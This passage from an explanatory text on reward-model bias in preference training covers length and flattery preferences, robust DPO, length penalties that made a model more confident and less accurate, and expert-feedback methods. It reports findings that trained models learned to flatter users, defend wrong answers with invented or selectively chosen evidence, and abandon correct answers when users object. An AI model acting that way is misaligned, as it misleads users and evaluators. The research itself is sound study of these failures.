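Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −ln P over the recorded choices, where P is the predicted probability of the choice that was made.

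The developer then trains the language model to maximise its average score minus β times its divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, using β × ln(new probability / old probability) as the score.

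This process can turn annotators' slight preference into a strong habit in the model. Suppose annotators comparing two equally good answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the trained model writes the longer one 98% of the time, even though nobody told it to use length.

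### What annotators prefer and how far they agree

The 60% in this example is realistic. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that annotators chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of comparisons across open datasets. Reward models trained on such data gave scores that correlated strongly with length.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a rule of preferring the longer answer matched 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 57.7% in another dataset, PRISM. The longer answer may often have been better, so these figures don't show that the annotators were wrong.

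People's preference for flattery is harder to excuse. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. After this training, evaluators with limited time approved more answers, though hardly more were correct. Lamparth and colleagues cite other studies in which annotators marked down expressions of uncertainty and noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text.

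Experts can disagree a great deal about how good an answer is. In a 2026 study, three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same answers about mental health. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The study used interviews to trace consistent differences between the psychiatrists to incompatible clinical frameworks, so carelessness was not the main cause.

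Preferences also vary between groups of annotators. The rule "choose neutrality over information" matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM but 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. A reward model could therefore learn to favour neutral answers if trained on PRISM and to avoid them if trained on Chatbot Arena.

### Random mistakes and shared tastes

Some recorded choices are simply mistakes, as when an annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. Robust DPO adapts Natarajan and colleagues' correction for wrong labels to comparisons. If a share ε of the choices is flipped at random, the corrected loss is

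[(1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) − ε × L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. With enough data, and a model flexible enough to fit them, the result is a predicted preference of (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where s is the share of recorded choices for an answer.

Suppose annotators prefer answer A 90% of the time, but 20% of the records are flipped. The records then favour A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. Ordinary training learns 74%, while robust DPO recovers (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90%.

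Robust DPO can strengthen a preference that annotators share. If they choose the longer of two equally good answers in 60% of the records, the same correction raises that to (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 67%. The method assumes that random flips have diluted the annotators' real preference, and it does not account for whether they should prefer longer answers.

Differences between annotators can help if some of them don't share the unwanted preference. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat each annotator's preferences as depending on a few hidden factors, and look for the factors that all annotators use. If one annotator responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and politeness, the shared factors are accuracy and clarity.

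They prove that this can recover the relevant factors without anyone naming the shortcuts, provided that preferences depend linearly on the factors and vary enough between annotators. Every annotator must also respond to every relevant factor, and no shortcut may influence them all. If they all prefer longer answers, the method can't distinguish length from quality. The method would in effect forbid a relevant feature such as accuracy if even one annotator ignored it, because it would no longer be a shared factor. Ng and colleagues focus their experiments instead on the case where the developer already has a measure of the shortcut.

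### Length is partly informative

Developers more often name the shortcut themselves, usually length. Some subtract points for each token (a word or part of a word). Others balance the training data so that the answers annotators chose are, on average, no longer than those they rejected, or split the reward model into a length part and a quality part and discard the length part.

Length can reflect quality, though. A longer explanation may cover more of what the user needs, and research that Lamparth and colleagues cite attributes part of the correlation between reward and length to real content. Suppose half of all prompts ask for explanations, where the longer answer is better 80% of the time, and half ask for simple facts, where it is better 40% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer is right 60% of the time, while ignoring length and choosing at random is right 50% of the time.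 Choosing the longer explanation but the shorter factual answer is right 70% of the time. As with identity terms in comments, whether a model should use length depends on the case.

Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, found on real preferences that balancing the data and discarding the length part both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but also made the reward model worse at predicting annotators' choices. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

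Bu and colleagues proposed keeping the length part of the reward and learning how much it should count for each prompt. They then trained a language model with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a baseline model trained on the uncorrected reward. The baseline model's answers averaged 261 tokens.

| Treatment of length | Wins | Losses | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
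| Balance the data | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| Discard the length part | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Weight length by prompt | 37% | 28% | 228 |

AI judges tend to prefer long answers, which may explain some of the losses in the first row. It can't explain the third row, where the judge preferred the shorter answers. Still, each result comes from a single training run. The doubled failure rate also counts disagreement with annotators, so even a method that correctly removed an unjustified preference for long answers would do badly on it.

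The amount by which balancing lowers the reward model's accuracy also varies between studies. On the same dataset, Bu and colleagues found a drop of 3.2 points, while Singhal and colleagues found a drop from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing.

### Removing a feature by projection

Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens to the language model after a developer removes a feature from the reward. They start from a fixed collection of prompts and answers, the audit set, and measure features such as length and stated confidence for each answer. They then fit the reward model's scores by least squares:

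reward = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

Removing length means subtracting its term, so the corrected reward is the old reward minus g₁ × length. Statisticians call this a projection. Repeating the fit on the audit set then gives a weight of exactly zero on length and leaves the other weights unchanged, so a check for length on that set will always pass.

But the developer trains the language model on its own answers, in which the features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues classify what happens by comparing two language models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average level of any other shortcut changed.

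| Change in true quality | No other shortcut changed | Another shortcut changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
| None | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature was informative and should not have been forbidden. Trying several fractions of the term is a direct test for a wrongly forbidden feature. If the developer only subtracted too much, subtracting some fraction of the term will give a better language model than leaving the reward alone. If the feature was informative, no fraction will help.

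The result can also depend on the audit set the developer used to estimate g₁. In a simulated example, changing only the average length of the audit answers turned contaminated success into harmful substitution. A length correction based on human choices may therefore have a different effect from one based on an AI judge's.

### Why a fixed audit set cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy, each with a variance of 1. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The features are unrelated in the audit set, and the developer removes length.

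The proof then considers four starting language models. In their answers, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, but length is correlated with one or both of them to different degrees. If the features are normally distributed and β = 1, removing length from the reward changes average confidence and average accuracy by minus their respective correlations with length.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
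|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers, their true quality and both versions of the reward are identical in all four rows, so any score based on them must be too, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every answer. Adding more features or answers to the fixed set would not help tell the rows apart.

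In the original proof, the correlation between length and confidence is +0.5, so confidence falls when the developer removes length. This fall counts as substitution, which is defined as any change in another shortcut. The table reverses the sign, so confidence rises instead. That case is more worrying, and the argument still holds.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the order of the answers and the ranking accuracy stay the same, but the language model behaves as if β had doubled, so it moves less far from its starting point. Removing a feature usually changes the scale of the reward somewhat.

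The theorem shows that the same audit scores can accompany different outcomes, not that they usually do, so the scores can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of label noise. Their benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models worked for picking the best of several answers, and 0.61 with how well they worked for training a language model.

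According to a second theorem, measuring the outputs of both trained language models is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which are based on changes in quality and in the other shortcuts. The practical difficulty is measuring true quality and deciding which features to count as shortcuts.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

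Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a widely used reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four copies at each setting. The penalty was fixed rather than estimated from an audit set.

They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. For TriviaQA, the models also stated how confident they were in each answer.

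| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
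| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The largest penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate and more confident. Neither side effect appeared in training without a penalty, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both side effects and considered the training a success.

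Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution and identify stated confidence as the new shortcut. Their explanation is plausible, since other studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers and that models often write more when they are unsure. Penalising length could therefore discourage hedging.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher caused the change, or whether the penalised models refused more questions. The experiment used only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the largest penalty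 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

Flattery was another possible substitute. A separate analysis looked at 14,375 answers to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour flattering answers. But in the training experiment, the rate at which models abandoned correct answers under pressure did not change significantly. That is a narrower test of flattery, and the starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which left less room for an increase.

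### Published corrections under new tests

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

The first correction, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts this estimated effect from the reward. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction.

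The two measures can differ because the first mixes answers to different prompts. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, but a reward model chooses only among answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the chosen answers were slightly worse for two reward models, slightly better for two and about the same for one. On mathematics problems, the share of one reward model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

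The second correction, by some of the same researchers as the new study, removes a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. On the general instructions, it reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four. The researchers had not measured confidence or flattery in the chosen answers, so they could not rule out a contaminated success for those four.

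They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning:

- Five show quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests.
- Twelve report better trained models or chosen answers, but do not report changes across a stated list of other shortcuts.
- Thirteen do not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers.

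None of these papers reports enough to establish a clean success, and none measured confidence in the trained model's answers. Many of the corrections may have worked, but the published results are also consistent with substitution.

Even a study that followed all of Lamparth and colleagues' advice could rule out substitution only among the shortcuts on its list, as they acknowledge. The same coverage problem affects image classifiers. Their method compares averages, so it would miss a correction that made some answers much more confident and others much less. It also classes each feature as either relevant or a shortcut. Under their definition, a partly informative feature usually counts as relevant, so a harmful shift towards it would not count as substitution.

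### Methods that report no loss

Several recent methods aim to remove more than one bias at once, and some reportedly cause no overall loss. Two of them were tested on RM-Bench, which measures whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy part, the incorrect answer is in the Hard part, and the two match in style in the Normal part.

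Wang and colleagues use a method called patterning, in which they estimate how each training comparison affects the reward model's performance on each part of RM-Bench, then reweight the comparisons and retrain. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that adjusts the reward model without retraining it. CIRM finds neurons whose activity tracks any of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. It then fixes those neurons at their median values. The table also includes Huang and colleagues' length correction, which Shinoda and colleagues tested for comparison.

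| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length correction | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
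| FsfairX | Length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases, but for different reasons. Patterning gained 14 points on Hard and lost 14 on Easy. This trade was intended, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often better answers are also more elaborate in practice. The length correction made a similar trade. On FsfairX it went so far that the reward model did much better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

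CIRM avoided the trade-off mostly because it changed accuracy little. On Hard, accuracy rose 2 points with GRM and fell almost 1 point with FsfairX. Accuracy on Normal is the best guide to how well a reward model judges content, because style can't help there. No method changed it by more than 2 points.

Patterning also lowered accuracy by 44 points on the Easy comparisons for safety prompts that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced this largely to the lower weight on training comparisons in which annotators had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal, where length was a sign of helpfulness. A target that treated each subject area separately gained 10 points on Hard and lost only 6 on Easy. However, it lowered accuracy on a second benchmark by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The researchers did not train a language model on the corrected rewards,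 so the effect on its answers is unknown.

Shinoda and colleagues trained language models, using each reward model to rank answers for DPO. When they trained a Llama model on GRM's rankings, CIRM raised the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%. Its answers stayed about the same length, at 2,201 characters compared with 2,193. With a Gemma model, the win rate fell slightly, from 57.2% to 56.6%, and so did the score on a second benchmark. These results suggest that CIRM does little damage, but they don't show that it removed much bias from the trained models. The main comparisons measure quality and length, not confidence or flattery.

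Ye and colleagues instead penalise a reward model during training if its scores correlate with any listed shortcut, such as length, tone or flattery. They report better accuracy on new kinds of comparisons and less reliance on shortcuts in the trained language models. But the method depends on the list being correct. If true quality has a 0.3 correlation with length, a perfect reward model has the same correlation, and the method penalises it by 0.3² = 0.09 times the penalty's strength. Lamparth and colleagues consider the outcome undetermined because the evidence covers only three listed shortcuts.

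CausalRM, a method introduced by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't use a list. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and uses only the first to determine the reward. Training makes the first part predict annotators' choices using as little information as possible. It also fits a second predictor of the same choices to the other part, and removes from that part whatever information allows the predictor to succeed.

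Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better language models on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery. However, the training defines the "causal" part by how well it predicts annotators' choices. If annotators share a taste for length, length helps predict their choices, so the training objective favors keeping it in the part that determines the reward. The tests for length and flattery can show whether those two biases remain, but not whether that part also contains untested tastes.

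## Training so that a wrong correction does limited harm

Developers who can't be sure a verdict is right can still limit the harm from acting on it. They can weigh the stakes before forbidding a feature, and choose a training method that gives the verdict only as much influence as its reliability justifies.

### How sure to be before forbidding a feature

Let p be the probability that a feature is a shortcut. Let G be the accuracy gained by forbidding it if it is a shortcut, and L the accuracy lost by forbidding it if it is relevant. Forbidding the feature gains pG on average and costs (1 − p)L, so it is worthwhile if

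p > L / (L + G)

If L is 8 points and G is 20, for example, the threshold is 8/28, or about 29%. The developer should then forbid a feature with a 35% chance of being a shortcut, even though it is probably relevant, because leaving a shortcut in place would do much more harm than forbidding a relevant feature.

| Loss if the feature is relevant (L) | Gain if it is a shortcut (G) | Forbid if the chance of a shortcut exceeds |
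|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 9% |
| 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 20 | 8 | 71% |

A developer can estimate L from ordinary test data, because a relevant feature works the same way there as it will in use. In the earlier example with features A and B, forbidding B lowers accuracy from 85% to 75%, so L is 10. To estimate G, the developer has to assume how the shortcut would behave in use. If B became random, a model that follows B would be right 50% of the time and a model restricted to A 75% of the time, so G would be 25 and the threshold would again be 29%. If B matched the label only 10% of the time, G would be 65 and the threshold 13%.

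The same mark from an overseer can therefore justify different actions, depending on the threshold for forbidding a feature. Suppose one feature in eight is a shortcut, and an overseer marks as shortcuts 60% of the actual shortcuts and 20% of the relevant features. A mark then triples the odds that a feature is a shortcut, from 1/7 to 3/7, which is a probability of 30%. That justifies forbidding the feature if the threshold is 29%, but not if it is 50%.

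In such a close case, investigating further is often better. With p = 30%, L = 8 and G = 20, forbidding the feature gains 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4 points on average. A developer who first found out for certain what the feature was would gain 0.3 × 20 = 6 points on average, which is 5.6 more than forbidding it without checking.

The rule can mislead because it treats each feature separately. In UrbanCars, correcting for the background lowered accuracy on images where only the second object was misleading, so G can be negative for some groups if another shortcut remains. L can also fall mostly on one group of people, as it did in the breast cancer model, and a developer who uses average accuracy will then set the threshold too low for that group.

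### Treating a verdict as evidence

A developer can combine an overseer's verdict on a feature with the training data, instead of fully allowing or banning the feature. *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that does this for problems with few examples and many features.

Their model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Each feature has a switch. If the switch is off, the feature's weight is zero, and if it is on, the weight is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The researchers define a feature's relevance as the probability that its switch is on, given the training data. An expert then labels a feature "relevant" or "not relevant", and the researchers assume that this label matches the switch with probability π.

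By Bayes' theorem, an answer of "not relevant" divides the odds that a feature is relevant by π / (1 − π). Suppose the data give a feature a 0.95 probability of being relevant, which is odds of 19 to 1. If π is 0.9, the answer divides the odds by 9, and the probability falls to 0.68. If π is 0.7, it divides them by 2.33, and the probability falls only to 0.89.

| Relevance according to the data | After "not relevant", π = 0.7 | π = 0.9 | π = 0.99 |
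|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The model's predictions average over both positions of the switch, so the feature's average weight is proportional to the probability that the feature is relevant. In the example, a mistaken "not relevant" reduces the weight by 29% if π is 0.9 and by 6% if π is 0.7, whereas a strict prohibition would remove it. The protection depends on a realistic value of π, which a developer can estimate with planted features or an audit.

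The model also calculates which feature to ask about next, choosing the one whose answer should change its predictions most. Starting with 100 restaurant reviews, Daee and colleagues needed an average of 25 questions chosen this way to lower the squared error of predicted star ratings from 1.20 to 1.18. The same improvement took 185 randomly chosen questions, or 94 more randomly chosen reviews without any questions.

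The expert in that test was simulated with a model trained on about 3,000 other reviews. In a test with real people, ten students and researchers judged 824 words and phrases from reviews of kitchen products, with π set to 0.7. For all ten participants, predictions improved faster when the chosen questions came first than when the order was random.

### Two cancer experts

In *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tried the approach on a harder problem. They had cell samples from 51 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and wanted to predict how strongly each sample would respond to 12 drugs. There were 3,032 genetic features, about 60 times the number of patients.

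A senior researcher and a doctoral candidate each judged 168 of the features for each drug, or 2,016 feature-drug pairs. They could also say whether a feature raised or lowered the response. The model started with an average π of 0.9 and adjusted it according to how well the expert's answers fitted the data.

Without expert help, the average squared error was 0.93, compared with 1.06 for always predicting the average response. The senior researcher's answers lowered the error to 0.86 and the doctoral candidate's to 0.92. Almost all of this gain came from the answers about direction. With only the answers about relevance, the error was 0.93 for both experts.

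The study provides very little evidence about wrong prohibitions, because the experts hardly ever forbade anything. The senior researcher answered "not relevant" 13 times and the doctoral candidate never did. Both mostly answered "I don't know" (1,771 and 1,563 times).

The averages also don't show that the error rose for some drugs. It rose for two with the senior researcher's answers, most of all for idelalisib (from 1.12 to 1.25), and for four with the doctoral candidate's. Three of those four drugs block the same target, and the experts had said their answers applied to every drug in such a group. One mistaken belief could therefore have affected all three, although with only 51 patients, some of these changes may be due to chance.

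### Experts who repeat what the model shows them

The Bayesian calculation assumes that the expert's answer is evidence independent of the training data. This fails if the expert has seen the model's own estimate. If the data give a source tag a 0.95 probability of being relevant and the expert repeats that figure, a simple calculation counts the same evidence twice and raises the probability to 0.997.

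*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) proposes a correction that assumes users combine what they already know with the displayed estimate by Bayes' theorem. Dividing the odds in the user's answer by the displayed odds then leaves only what the user added. A user who repeats a displayed 0.95 has added nothing, so the relevance stays at 0.95. If the display showed 0.16 and the user answered 0.74, the user's own knowledge multiplied the odds by about 15.

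They tested this with 48 students and researchers, excluding three who skipped most questions or finished implausibly fast. Participants used sliders to rate how relevant 70 words and phrases were to a product's star rating. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's estimates for the other.

| Feedback used | Squared error on new reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
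| Sliders started at the model's estimates | 1.744 |
| The same answers, corrected for repetition | 1.705 |

The correction lowered the error for all 22 participants who had seen the estimates. It also reduced the correlation between their feedback and the model's estimates from 0.46 to −0.02.

This method mainly helps when overseers miss shortcuts, because an overseer who defers to the model will tend to approve whatever features it already uses. It does not help when overseers wrongly prohibit a relevant feature. For any single feature, the corrected probability is exactly the one the user gave, so if a user mistakenly sets a relevant feature to 0.05, the method leaves it at 0.05.

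Showing overseers the model's results can still be useful. In *Approximate Bayesian Computation with Domain Expert in the Loop*, Bharti, Filstroff and Kaski (2022) fitted a simulator of radio signals by comparing six summary statistics of simulated and measured signals. They deliberately corrupted one statistic, which pushed some of the simulator's estimated settings to the edge of the allowed range. A radio expert who saw the estimates with and without that statistic correctly excluded it, and the results stayed fairly stable. But the test involved only one expert and one conspicuous fault, and the researchers warn that users who are routinely shown such comparisons could end up amplifying noise.

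Bharti and colleagues also show that assigning a reliability to an expert does not limit harm by itself. In a test with a simulated expert, their method had to select the right two of five statistics. It succeeded in all 100 runs when π was 1, in 72 when π was 0.9, and in 27 when π was 0.75. The method uses the same formula as the regression model, but it starts from even odds and then includes or excludes each statistic outright. Any π above 0.5 therefore makes it follow the expert's verdict completely, even when the verdict is wrong.

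### When the data overrule a correct verdict

A more basic limit of these regression models is that they treat a feature as relevant if it helps predict the answer in the training data, which a shortcut also does. The simulated restaurant expert's "knowledge" came entirely from more reviews of the same kind, so a misleading word that predicted ratings throughout the collection would have been labeled relevant.

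If the data put the source tag's relevance at 0.99 and an overseer with a π of 0.9 correctly forbids the tag, its relevance falls only to 0.92 and the model keeps using it. The calculation would be the same if the overseer had wrongly forbidden the horse's shape, so evidence from the data overrules correct prohibitions as readily as wrong ones.

More data of the same kind make this worse. If a feature starts with even odds of being relevant and the first batch of data raises that probability to 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1. A second, equally informative batch raises them to 361 to 1. The overseer's verdict still divides the odds by only 9, which leaves the probability of relevance at 0.98.

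Learning π from the data, as in the cancer study, can make an overseer's correct verdicts weaken their other ones. When an overseer correctly forbids several strong shortcuts, each verdict conflicts with the training data, so the model lowers its estimate of that overseer's reliability and gives less weight to their other verdicts.

The remedy is to separate whether a feature predicts the label in the training data from whether it will keep predicting the label in use. The overseer is judging whether it will hold in use, which ordinary training data can't establish. Overruling that judgment therefore requires data from changed conditions or an intervention.

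Suppose one feature in eight is a shortcut, and an overseer who is right 90% of the time forbids a feature. The probability that it is a shortcut rises from 12.5% to 56%. The feature matched the label 85% of the time in training, and the developer now collects 20 cases from a new hospital. A relevant feature should still match 85% of the time there, while we assume a shortcut would match half the time.

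| Matches in 20 new cases | Effect on the odds of a shortcut | Chance that the feature is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | | 56% |
| 16 | Divided by 39 | 3% |
| 10 | Multiplied by 840 | 99.9% |

Twenty well-chosen cases from a new hospital can reverse or confirm the overseer's judgment, which thousands more from the original hospital could not do. This works only if the shortcut's correlation with the correct answer is different in the new hospital.

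Overseers can test a feature by changing it and checking whether the correct answer changes. Removing the tag from a photograph of a horse leaves a picture of a horse, so the tag is not what makes the label correct. Checking whether the model's output changes would only show whether the model uses the feature. In medicine, the necessary intervention may be impossible. For example, nobody could ethically withhold intensive care from asthma patients to find out whether asthma protects them.

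### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

Other research examines how many errors a learner will make if some of the corrections it receives are wrong. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) studies a learner that receives examples one at a time. For each one, it predicts a label and cites an earlier example with that label as its explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that distinguishes the two examples.

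Suppose the learner calls a dolphin a fish and cites a halibut. The teacher answers that the dolphin is a mammal and, unlike the halibut, has no gills. The learner then adds the condition "has gills" to its rule for the halibut's group. If an example fits none of the rules, the learner guesses the label of the first example it received, and starts a new rule if that guess is wrong.

The theory assumes that the examples fall into m groups, each with one label, and that any two groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature. With a perfect teacher, an earlier algorithm makes at most about m² mistakes, however many features there are. Dasgupta and Sabato prove that no algorithm can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor.

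They then allow k exceptions, which are examples on which the teacher may give a wrong label or a feature that doesn't separate the groups. For instance, a teacher might say that a dolphin differs from a halibut because the dolphin is longer than a person. That is true of those two animals, but the rule for fish would then exclude large sharks.

Treating every exception as correct and adding groups to account for it can require an enormous number of groups. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no features and every example has the same label, so one group is enough. The teacher then gives a different label to the example that has none of the features. No two of the examples with exactly one feature can now share a group, because no single feature is present in both and absent from the exception. This one wrong label increases the number of groups from one to at least 1,001, and the limit on mistakes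 from about 1 to about a million.

Dasgupta and Sabato avoid this by delaying corrections. If at most s exceptions involve the same feature and the same rule, their algorithm changes a rule only after s + 1 examples support the same change, so at least one of those examples is not an exception. The algorithm also deletes rules that collect too many conditions or too many conflicting suggestions. It makes at most (m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2) mistakes.

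*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents a simpler algorithm with a much lower limit on mistakes. The algorithm acts on every correction immediately but deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. A sound rule needs at most m − 1 conditions, one for each other group, so a longer rule must contain an error or have started from one. The limit is m(m − 1) + mk, so each exception causes at most m additional mistakes.

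If every group has its own label, a third algorithm can repair a rule by removing single conditions, and it starts new rules only occasionally. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k. The table gives the limits for ten groups. The limit for the 2020 algorithm allows for the possibility that all the exceptions involve the same feature.

| Exceptions | 2020 algorithm | 2022 algorithm | 2022 algorithm, one label per group |
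|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 20 | 6,330 | 290 | 300 |
| 100 | 111,210 | 1,090 | 780 |

These are worst-case limits, so actual performance could be much better. They matter most when exceptions keep occurring. If 2% of a long stream of examples are exceptions and there are ten groups, the simpler 2022 algorithm could be wrong up to 20% of the time. Sabato proves that another method can lower the error rate to nearly 2%, but no efficient version is known.

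The guarantees cover occasional errors about which feature separates two groups, but not a teacher who is consistently wrong in a way that fits the data. If nearly all waterbirds in the stream are over water and the teacher always names water as the difference, the learner will see few exceptions and make few mistakes until the backgrounds change.

### Partial penalties

A developer can also weaken a feature without removing it. Suppose a relevant feature should keep its full weight of 1 and a shortcut should have a weight of 0, and that the cost of a wrong weight grows with the square of the error. If the model keeps a weight of w, the average cost is

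(1 − p) × L × (1 − w)² + p × G × w²

The best weight is (1 − p)L / ((1 − p)L + pG). With p = 30%, L = 8 and G = 20, that is 0.48.

| Weight kept | Cost if relevant | Cost if a shortcut | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forbidden) | 8.0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.48 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 (left alone) | 0 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

Keeping about half of a prohibited feature's weight roughly halves the average harm compared with keeping all of it or none. It also reduces the harm from a wrong prohibition from 8 points to about 2, but it protects less when the prohibition is right. It doesn't help with missed shortcuts, because the developer has no reason to weaken a feature that nobody marked.

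The advantage can disappear when the model chooses between two classes. In Alavi's linear model, a group's predictions all change at once when its margin crosses zero, so halving a shortcut's weight may correct all of them or none.

### Training on mislabelled concepts

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with wrong values, such as "brown wing" recorded for a bird with red wings. Ordinary training pushes a model towards every recorded value. Its method, concept preference optimisation, adapts DPO, a method for training language models directly on comparisons. At each step, it draws a value from the model's current predictions and treats the recorded value as better than the drawn one. If the two are the same, that concept causes no update.

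If q is the model's current probability for the recorded value, the average push towards that value is (1 − q)², compared with 1 − q in ordinary training. When the model is undecided (q = 0.5), the push is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort these updates less than they distort ordinary updates. But the proof compares only the absolute size of the distortion, so it would also hold for ordinary training with every update halved. Correct labels also have less influence. If 60% of the records for a set of similar images correctly show red wings, ordinary training settles on a probability of 60%, and by this formula the new method settles on 55%.

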